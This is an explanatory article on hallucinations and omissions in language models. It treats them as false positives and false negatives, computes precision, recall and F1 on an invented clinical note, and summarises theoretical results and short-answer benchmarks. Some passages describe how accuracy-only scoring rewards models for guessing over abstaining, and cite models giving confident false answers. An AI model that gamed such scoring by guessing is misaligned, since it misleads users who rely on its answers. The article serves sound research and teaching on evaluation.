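# Hallucinations and omissions in language models: false positives and false negatives in generated answers

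## What counts as a hallucination, an ungrounded claim and an omission

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and draft notes. The resulting text can contain a statement that is false or unsupported, which researchers call a hallucination, or lack a statement that the reader needed, which they call an omission. In medical testing terms, these are roughly a false positive and a false negative.

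Here is an invented example of both. A doctor writes a letter with ten facts about a patient, and a model condenses it into a note for the next doctor.

| The doctor's letter | The model's note |
|---|---|
| The patient is 64. | same |
| She has high blood pressure. | same |
| She came in because of dizziness. | same |
| The dizziness began two weeks ago. | same |
| Her blood pressure was 104/62. | same |
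| She will come back in a week. | same |
| Her dose of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, is 5 mg a day. | Her dose of amlodipine is 10 mg a day. |
| She is allergic to penicillin. | missing |
| She does not smoke. | missing |
| She should stop the drug if the dizziness gets worse. | missing |
| (nothing) | Her father had a stroke. |

The note contains eight claims, which are short statements that someone can check separately. Six match the letter and two do not. Four of the letter's ten facts are missing from the note, including the dose, which counts as missing because the note has a different one.

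### Two standards for the same claim

The patient's father may well have had a stroke, but nothing in the letter supports the claim. Whether the claim is an error therefore depends on whether one checks it against the father's medical history or against the letter. A doctor who has only the note cannot tell that the letter doesn't support it.

*Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes grounding from factuality. An answer is grounded if a reader can trace every claim in it to a document in a collection that the user chose. A healthcare company, for instance, may want its chatbot to rely only on articles that the company considers authoritative. An answer is factual if it agrees with what people commonly accept about the world. A claim is therefore grounded if a named source supports it and ungrounded if the source does not, whether or not the claim is true.

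Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give a real example of a true but ungrounded detail. A BBC article reported that the politician Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without mentioning the year of the election. One model's single-sentence summary put the election in 2016. The year was right, and the journalist who summarised the same article had added it too, but it was not in the article. (The rest of the model's sentence was a mess. It turned Goldsmith into "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour candidacy.)

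Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with the reporter Thomas Germain, describes the opposite case, a claim that is grounded but false. Germain published a page on his own website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with himself in first place, and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were giving the ranking to people who asked. The page supported their answers, but Germain had written it as a joke.

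Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a medical version of the same trick. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania, and in early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two research papers about it. By April of that year, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as a real condition, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted it. At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." A passage describing the symptoms supports the claim that the disease exists, but the paper as a whole does not, so whether a claim is grounded depends on how much of the source one reads.

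The same sentence can also be a hallucination under one of the two standards and correct under the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might call it correct.

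Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should state three choices in advance: the reference that determines what is true, the part of that reference the model could see, and the rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Each claim is then classed as true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. They point out that without those choices, it is unclear what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced. Their definition of a hallucination is narrower than most. The letter neither confirms nor rules out the father's stroke, so they would probably class that claim as unknown and not count it as a hallucination, while Maynez and colleagues would count it.

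### How the word widened

"Hallucination" once had a positive, or at least neutral, meaning. In computer vision, hallucinating a face meant adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of it. Liu and colleagues trace the negative sense in language research to machine translation, where the word referred to output unrelated to the source sentence.

Research on summaries then introduced a distinction, still in use, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators judge five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by models and one by the journalist. The annotators marked every stretch of text that the article did not support and classified it as intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic hallucinations, like the 10 mg dose, misrepresent material in the source, while extrinsic ones, like the father's stroke, add material from outside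 it. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

Those models and their rates are long obsolete, but the underlying disagreement is still relevant. The journalists' own summaries often contained true information that was missing from the articles, and Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on whether a summary may do this. They thought it may if the additions are correct and improve the summary, as a writer's knowledge of the game can improve a sports report. That is a reasonable rule for sports reports but a bad one for the doctor's note, because the next doctor needs to know what the letter contained and can't tell a true addition from a false one by reading the note.

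When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, there was often no source to contradict, and "hallucination" came to cover false statements in general. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a recent survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines hallucination as fluent content that is either factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses a broader definition: any answer outside F(q), the set of acceptable answers to a question q. Taken literally, this counts every failure as a hallucination, including an answer that is merely incomplete. Li and colleagues note that a correct answer in unexpected wording would also fall outside the set. They add a category, "procedural hallucination", for answers in which every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports any of them, so the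 model is right by luck.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject the wider use of the term in *HalluLens* and separate hallucination from factual error. They say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its input or its training data, whether or not the output is true. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were Tokyo 2021. That answer became false after the 2024 Paris games, but they don't call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a model is given a document that says the 2024 games took place on Mars and is asked where the games were according to the document. If it answers Paris, it hallucinates under their definition because the answer contradicts the document, even though the games did take place in Paris.

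This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Newer documents can help a model whose knowledge is out of date, but a model that ignores the document it is given needs a different remedy. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookshop, which no training data can describe.

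Sellers of AI products have used the word even more loosely. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of AI tools for legal research, reports that one executive at Thomson Reuters appeared to mean only invented cases or statutes, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but in one exchange its tool linked to a real case and presented it as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. To cover such errors, the researchers defined an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that does not support it.

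The word "hallucination" is now generally used in a sense that includes both standards: a plausible statement by a model that is false or that nothing available to the model supports. The 10 mg dose is a hallucination, and so is the father's stroke if the model had only the letter to go on. Germain's hot-dog title is a hallucination because it is false, although it is grounded. The year 2016 is not a hallucination, because it was true and the model could have learned it in training, but it is still ungrounded with respect to the article.

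In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external cause. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experience, so the word misleadingly suggests that it is conscious. They prefer "confabulation", which means producing incorrect narrative details without recognising that they are incorrect. Patients with some kinds of dementia or brain injury do this, and models appear to do it too. Smith and colleagues concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid than "hallucination".

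"Confabulation" does seem a closer description, but adopting it would not end the confusion. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that patients and models behave alike, for example in filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The word also has a second technical meaning already. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate it. A model confabulates in this sense if it is asked several times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, but not if it repeats the same popular misconception every time. Most of the research uses "hallucination", which is too well established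 to replace.

### Omission and abstention

An omission is information that the answer should have contained but does not. Deciding what an answer should contain is difficult. A summary is meant to leave things out, so a missing fact is not necessarily an omission.

In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter ties omissions to the purpose of the text. If a patient tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time, the summary of the consultation has to include it, because leaving it out may lead to the wrong diagnosis. Some other details can be left out, and including them may make the summary less useful. Before checking for omissions, someone has to decide which content is essential to the text's purpose, and that takes knowledge of the subject and the reader. Translation is an easier case, since everything in the original should normally appear in the translation.

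The usual way to find omissions is to list the facts that a good answer would contain, called reference facts, and check the answer against the list. Two competent people can write different lists. In the invented letter, leaving out the penicillin allergy could kill the patient, while the fact that she does not smoke is useful but unlikely to matter this week. A clerk who only books appointments needs neither fact, so for that clerk the note has no omissions.

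An answer can be free of hallucination and still be useless. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model must answer from a supplied document. In one example, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told, in effect, that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. This reply is fully grounded, but it omits the document's specifics about cost, geography and wildlife. Because a model could earn a high score by being vague, the test disqualifies such responses and scores them as inaccurate. The resulting factuality score therefore combines ungrounded claims with a kind of omission.

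Other scoring rules do not penalize omissions. *Hallucination-Free?* counts an accurate answer as correct even if it does not fully address the question. It labels an answer "incomplete" if it is a refusal, or if it is correct but ungrounded, meaning that it cites no authority. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case, it is "misgrounded" and counts as a hallucination. If it cites no case, it is incomplete, because it makes no false assertion but lacks the authority that a lawyer needs.

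Researchers have paid far less attention to omissions than to hallucinations. In early 2026 Reiter did a quick keyword search of the papers from two leading conferences on language technology. For ACL 2025 he found 96 papers mentioning hallucination and none mentioning omission, and for EMNLP 2025 he found 64 mentioning hallucination and one mentioning omission. In an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. The search probably exaggerates the neglect, because it would miss work that discusses omissions under names such as "coverage", "completeness" or "recall", but vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 160 to one.

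Abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know, is the extreme case of leaving things out. Bang and colleagues note that it prevents hallucinated content without adding any knowledge. It is an error only if there was something to say. Declining is the right response to the question about the bookshop that does not exist, but if the model could have answered from the document it was given, abstaining omits the whole answer. Liu and colleagues describe a program that has to submit a form on a web page but has overlooked the "Submit" button. If it reports that it is unsure how to proceed, it avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted. Hedged answers fall between abstention and a plain assertion. Liu and colleagues advise keeping the hedges when breaking an answer into claims, because "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims.

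### False positives and false negatives

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" come from tests with a yes-or-no result. A test for a disease gives a false positive when it indicates disease in a healthy person, and a false negative when it misses the disease in a sick person. The same terms can be applied to every claim that a written answer might have contained, since each claim is either in the answer or missing from it, and either belongs there or does not. The six matching claims in the doctor's note belong there, so they are true positives. The dose of 10 mg and the father's stroke are in the note but do not belong there, so they are false positives. The four facts that belong in the note but are missing are false negatives.

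Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, adopt this mapping for AI tools that work from patient records. Any claim that the patient's data do not substantiate is a false positive, and any important information that is in the data but not in the output is a false negative. A tool that suggests diagnoses, for example, may cite a medical history that the patient does not have, or may miss the piece of history that would have pointed to the right diagnosis. The mapping is broader than the word "hallucination" in one respect. People seldom use that word for a program that fills in fields in a database, but a field wrongly marked "diabetic" is a false positive all the same. (Roberts and colleagues go on to argue that failures to find the relevant records will limit these tools more than hallucinations will.)

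They also admit that the fit is imperfect. False positives and false negatives are discrete categories, but a model often produces a whole paragraph, which can be wrong or just mediocre in several ways at once. In one of their examples, a tool bases its answer on an out-of-date lab result. They class this as an error of omission because the newest result is missing. But the answer also leaves the reader believing something false, and may do so even if every sentence in it is accurate as of its date.

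A deeper mismatch concerns the true negatives, which are the claims that an answer rightly leaves out. A disease test has a definite number of true negatives, the healthy people it clears. But the doctor's note rightly leaves out the claims that the patient is diabetic, that she is 65, that she is 66, that she plays the cello, and so on without end. As Roberts and colleagues note, a generative system can produce an unlimited number of different outputs.

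This rules out the most familiar score of all. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, true positives and true negatives together. The note has six true positives and six errors. With no true negatives its accuracy would be 6/12, or 50%. If someone decided to count 100 false claims that the note avoided, accuracy would be 106/112, about 95%, and with 10,000 of them it would exceed 99.9%. The note is the same in each case. The false positive rate as statisticians define it, the share of real negatives that come out positive, is unavailable for the same reason. What goes by the name of a "hallucination rate" is usually something else, such as the share of an answer's claims that are unsupported or the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. (A quiz with one right answer per question does have an accuracy, because there one counts questions.)

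### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall can both be calculated without counting true negatives. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* gives the standard definitions. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false positives. Recall is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. For a written answer, precision is the share of its claims that are supported, and recall is the share of the required facts that it includes.

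If all ten facts in the letter belong in the note, the figures are:

- precision = 6 / (6 + 2) = 6/8 = 0.75
- recall = 6 / (6 + 4) = 6/10 = 0.60

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a high F1 requires both to be high. A note containing only the claim "The patient is 64" would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of only 0.18. A model that abstains makes no claims, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined (0/0). Anyone who averages precision over many answers has to decide how to treat abstentions.

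These scores are less exact than they look, because they depend on how someone divides and selects the facts. Suppose a second person splits the dose into two facts, that the patient takes amlodipine and that the dose is 5 mg. The letter now has eleven facts, and seven of the note's nine claims are right. Precision rises to 0.78 and recall to 0.64, although the note hasn't changed. The choice of reference facts matters even more. If a doctor decides that only five facts are essential (the dizziness, the blood pressure reading, the dose, the allergy and the instruction about stopping the drug), the note contains two of them and recall falls to 0.40. F1 also weights every fact on the list equally, so the penicillin allergy counts no more than the smoking.

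The wrong dose combines both kinds of error. It puts a false claim in the note in place of the true one, so it lowers both precision and recall. Deleting the line about the dose raises precision from 6/8 to 6/7 but leaves recall at 6/10, because the note still omits the correct dose. Correcting the dose raises precision to 7/8 and recall to 7/10. A method that reduces hallucinations only by deleting doubtful claims can therefore raise a text's precision without making it more informative.

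Omitting a single word can create a falsehood. The note left out the fact that the patient does not smoke. If the model had included it but dropped the "not", the note would contain a ninth claim, that she smokes, which is false. If the model had also included the instruction about amlodipine but dropped the "if", the next doctor would read that she should stop taking the drug. Precision would now be 6/10. Recall would still be 6/10, since both facts would still be missing, but the note would be much more dangerous than the original.

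### Errors in the answer and errors of the checker

All these counts depend on knowing which claims are supported. In large studies, a checker often makes that judgment. A checker is a program or model that inspects an answer for hallucinations or omissions, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a sound passage that the checker flags, and a missed error is a faulty passage that it doesn't flag. Suppose a checker reads the doctor's note, flags the correct claim that the dizziness began two weeks ago and misses the invented stroke. It has made one mistake of each kind, but they cancel out in the count, so it still reports the correct precision of 6/8.

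The two levels are easy to confuse because a checker's results also have false positives and false negatives, and researchers differ on which verdict they call "positive". Jacovi and colleagues use "positive" to mean that a response is accurate, so a false positive in their results is a response that the checker approved even though it contains an ungrounded claim.

Their figures also show why accuracy can mislead even where true negatives can be counted. They tried three models of the time as checkers, each with seven sets of instructions, on about 400 responses that people had already labelled. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 84% of the responses but approved 98% of the faulty ones. A checker that approved everything would have been slightly more accurate, because well over four-fifths of the responses were sound. Jacovi and colleagues chose the instructions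 for each model by a measure that gives sound and faulty responses equal weight, but the three checkers still approved between 32% and 56% of the faulty responses.

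## Theory: why false statements and missing true ones are tied together

The wrong dose in the doctor's note lowered both precision and recall. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that something similar happens across everything a newly trained model can write. When the model has failed to learn a true statement, it tends to produce false ones instead. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, a program that sorts texts into valid ones and errors.

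### The "is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucination, an error is a plausible text that contains at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. In their theorem, a language model is a list of probabilities, one for each text, that add up to 1. The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so the result does not depend on the model copying bad data. They expect more errors with realistic data.

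The classifier has to sort a mixture. Half of it consists of valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training text, and half consists of errors picked uniformly at random. To use a language model as the classifier, one compares the probability it gives to each text with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. A text above that threshold counts as "valid", and any other text counts as an "error". The theorem is:

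err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the generative error rate, the probability that the model produces an error when it writes a text.
- **mis** is the misclassification rate, the share of the mixture that the classifier sorts wrongly.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Add up the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold, first as the model has them and then as they occur in the training text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

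In this invented example, the valid texts are the birthdays of ten people, all equally common, plus "I don't know", which never occurs in the training text. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so there are 3,640 errors. The model's training sample happened to include only eight of the ten people. The table shows four ways a model might handle the other two.

| Model's behaviour | err | 2 × mis | δ | Lower bound on err | True birthdays left out |
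|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability for the two over all 365 dates | 19.9% | 20.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 2 (barring lucky guesses) |
| Settles on one wrong date for each of the two | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20% | none | 2 |
| Replies "I don't know" instead of naming the two dates | 0% | 20.0% | 20% | none | 2 |
| Replies "I don't know" every time | 0% | 100% | 100% | none | 10 |

### The proof

1. Doubling the misclassification rate cancels the half-and-half mixing and leaves a sum of two parts. The false negatives are the valid texts to which the model gives too little probability, measured by how often they occur in the training text. The false positives are the errors to which it gives too much, measured as a share of all errors.
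2. Each false positive adds 1/|E| to that sum. The model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, since otherwise the classifier would have rejected it. The model therefore generates these errors at least as often as they count in the sum.
3. Suppose the false negatives make up a share m of the training text. The training text contains no errors, so the texts above the threshold make up the remaining 1 − m. In a calibrated model they also make up 1 − m of the output, which leaves m of the output for texts below the threshold. Valid texts can absorb very little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Everything beyond |V|/|E| has to sit on errors. If the model is miscalibrated, the amount shrinks by at most δ.
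4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the bound.

In the first row of the table, the model gives each date for the two missing people a probability of 1/3,650, just under the threshold of 1/3,640, so the classifier rejects both true birthdays, which make up 20% of the training text. The model has to assign that 20% of probability to something, and nearly all the available dates are wrong.

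A model can avoid false statements by always abstaining, as in the last row, but it then omits everything. The theorem still holds, but δ is 100%, so the lower bound falls below zero. The model in the third row does better. It also makes no false statements, but it omits only the same two birthdays as the models that guess. Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" doesn't reduce recall, just as deleting the wrong dose from the doctor's note doesn't. Abstention reduces recall only when the model would have been right.

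### Calibration

Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting. On days when a calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain above some level, the average forecast matches how often it rains. δ is the same check applied to a model at a single threshold. The check is weak, because a model that has learned nothing can pass it by giving every text the same probability.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, cross-entropy changes with s at a rate whose size is exactly δ. So whenever δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the cross-entropy, and training will tend to make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough.

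The argument doesn't need calibration if each question has exactly one right answer and the model can't abstain. For this case, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calculates false positives and false negatives separately, averaging each over all possible thresholds. The false negatives equal half the model's error rate, because every wrong choice displaces the right one. With C options per question, the false positives are at most the false negatives divided by C − 1. With two options, the two are equal.

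### Facts seen once

The theorem does not specify the misclassification rate, which depends on what the model has to learn. A model can learn to spell correctly from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can only guess a birthday it has not come across, since there is no pattern to infer it from.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. If 200 of the 1,000 sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log is about 20%. A large share of one-off sightings suggests that many species are still missing from the log.

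If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The hallucinations concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and the facts that appear once indicate how many of these people there are. The model could therefore memorise every birthday that appears once and still hallucinate at this rate.

The exact result covers random facts with no pattern. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If every question has the same number of wrong answers, w, then with a probability of at least 99%:

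err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, w is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 19%. With a million examples, the correction terms are much larger and the minimum falls to about 8%.

The right answer to an unseen question had no influence on training, so the proof can treat it as drawn at random after training has finished. No classifier can then do better than chance on it. The supplement also describes a calibrated program that nearly meets the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model imitates how often people abstain, whether or not it has the answer itself.

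Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. This link does not explain other hallucinations. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times in the training data. However, they have often invented books and articles, even though most real publications also appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause in such cases may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

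The trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, is a clearer case of a poor model. It predicted each word from only the two before it, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

### Covering everything without error

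Other researchers have studied whether a generator could ever stop making errors, and how much it would then have to leave out. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, which one can think of as the true statements. Both players have the same list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks a language from the list and names its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually comes up. After each turn, the algorithm must produce a string from that language that the adversary has not yet named, and it is never told whether it was right. The algorithm wins if, after some finite number of turns, it never makes another mistake.

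Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm can win for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that, in most interesting cases, no algorithm can identify the language the adversary has picked. The winning algorithm keeps a series of candidates that fit what it has seen, each narrower than the last, and generates from narrower ones over time. Early on it is too broad and produces invalid strings, and later it may be much too narrow. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how narrow a winning generator can be. If the language is English, a generator can win with a sentence that calls English good, then one that calls it very good, and so on, adding one "very" each time.

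Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas give an example with integers in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). One candidate language contains every integer, and each of the others contains all the integers from some starting point upwards. After the adversary names 7, the algorithm can safely reply 8 and keep giving numbers larger than any it has seen, forever. But it can't determine whether 6 is valid, so it risks hallucinating if it outputs 6 and omitting a valid string if it never does.

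Suppose the algorithm now has to output a whole set of strings each time, and the set must eventually contain every valid string still unnamed and nothing else. The adversary can always prevent this. It counts up from 7 until the algorithm outputs every unnamed integer from 7 up. Then it names 6 and continues upwards until the algorithm outputs every unnamed integer from 6 up, then names 5, and so on. If the algorithm never outputs the matching set at some stage, the adversary keeps counting upwards, and the algorithm fails because the language starts at the lowest number named so far. If the algorithm outputs the matching set at every stage, the language is all the integers, and each of those sets left out infinitely many of them.

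The same three researchers had already shown in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that this conflict is widespread. They replaced the adversary with random samples from the language. If no algorithm can identify the language from examples, no program that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can both avoid invalid output and cover everything valid. Charikar and Pabbaraju, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), constructed a list of languages for which no generator can do both, however it works. Kalavasis and colleagues then proved that, in general, a generator can do both exactly when the language can be identified. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings helps only a little. It still fails on the regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise and which are far simpler than human language.

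Two changes to the assumptions remove or reduce the conflict. The first is to provide negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. In the integer game, the algorithm can guess "all the integers" until it receives an invalid number, then move its starting point above that number. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, full coverage without errors is possible for every countable list. They take this as support for training models on human feedback, which identifies outputs to avoid.

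The other change is to ask for less coverage. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei measured breadth as a density. They put the valid strings in a fixed order, such as order of importance, and found what share of the first n the generator produces as n grows. They guaranteed a share of 1/8 with no errors after some point, then raised it to 1/2, the best possible, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). The share can't go higher because strings that the adversary names first don't count for the generator, and the adversary can name about half of them first even if the generator knows the language and so could avoid every false statement. Cai and colleagues show that the best share rises to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary fixes its order in advance and the generator may use random choices. These guarantees don't contradict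 the impossibility results, because a generator can cover half of an infinite set and still miss infinitely many strings.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, show that allowing more errors does not always increase coverage. They let a generator make errors forever, but only on a limited share of its turns. This makes some lists workable that were impossible before, all of them too large to number. For another list, a generator can stop making errors but covers a zero share of the true strings, and no amount of hallucination raises that share. They leave open when a higher error rate does increase coverage. They also found that counting errors by turn can mislead. A generator that repeats one true string 99 times for every new false one is wrong on only 1% of its turns, yet almost all its different statements are false.

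### What the theorems imply for deployed models

These results don't establish a minimum hallucination rate for the chatbots people use. The classification bound is strong only while δ is small, and training after pretraining can make δ large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the Nature paper, reproduces OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But a large δ doesn't ensure a low hallucination rate. The model in the second row of the table had a large δ and hallucinated slightly more than the calibrated model.

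Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis also covers models that search or reason. The inequality holds for these models because it holds for any list of probabilities, but its quantities change. A system that can look up an obituary doesn't need to have seen it in training, so the share of facts seen once no longer measures what the system can't answer. Reasoning can also correct errors caused by a poor model. Asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Search would not have helped with that question, and it can't find a birthday that nobody has published. The theorem also assumes there are no false sources, but search can retrieve them, as with Germain's hot-dog ranking.

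The results on coverage are further from practice. They guarantee that errors stop after a finite number of examples, but that number may be more than anyone will ever write. Negative examples remove the conflict only if they keep coming until every wrong candidate is ruled out, and human raters supply a limited number. Breadth also concerns everything a generator might ever say, not the completeness of a single answer, so a generator could cover half of all true statements and still leave the penicillin allergy out of the note. The theorems show that avoiding falsehood and covering the truth can be incompatible, but they can't be used to predict how often a medical summary will omit something.

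### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several writers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and Vempala, who also co-wrote the Nature paper, called an earlier paper "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate". The preprint limits the claim to base models, which have been through pretraining only. Its counterexample is a program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the preprint, says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

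The reply is correct, but it relies on omission. The program with the database never hallucinates because it leaves out nearly everything. The theorems show that a model can't reproduce the statistics of its training text, or cover every truth, without error, but they don't rule out a model that gives no answer when it lacks one.

The third model in the table is miscalibrated according to the theorem, because it says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. But it is very well calibrated in the everyday sense, since it answers only when it is right.

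Such a model is hard to build. The Nature paper also argues that most tests give no credit for abstaining and so keep rewarding guesses after pretraining. Even with better tests, a model has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, but a model with some Māori has to estimate whether its answer is right. Unless its estimates are perfect, it will sometimes give a wrong answer or withhold a right one.

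## Tests with short answers: right, wrong and declined

Wrong and declined answers are both easy to count in a quiz where every question has one known answer. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would have counted as declining. All three chatbots answered wrongly. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

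SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, has 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Each question has exactly one reference fact, so the terms used for the doctor's note also apply here. Declining is a false negative, and a wrong answer, like the 10 mg dose, is both a false positive and a false negative. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, therefore equals recall. Precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

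### Two models, two rankings

Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA results on OpenAI's website for two small models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The first three rows of this table are their figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 75 |
| Not attempted | 52 | 1 |
| Accuracy (recall) | 22% | 24% |
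| Precision | 22/48 = 46% | 24/99 = 24% |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Net score (correct minus incorrect) | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini wins on accuracy and loses on precision, F1 and net score. It gets two more questions right than GPT-5-mini and 49 more wrong. Taking off even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer is enough to put GPT-5-mini in front. Neither model does well, since both are wrong more often than they are right.

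### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. That is more than zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

Accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), so every guess is worth making, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The net score has a penalty of 1, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to a 75% chance of being right, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

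The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

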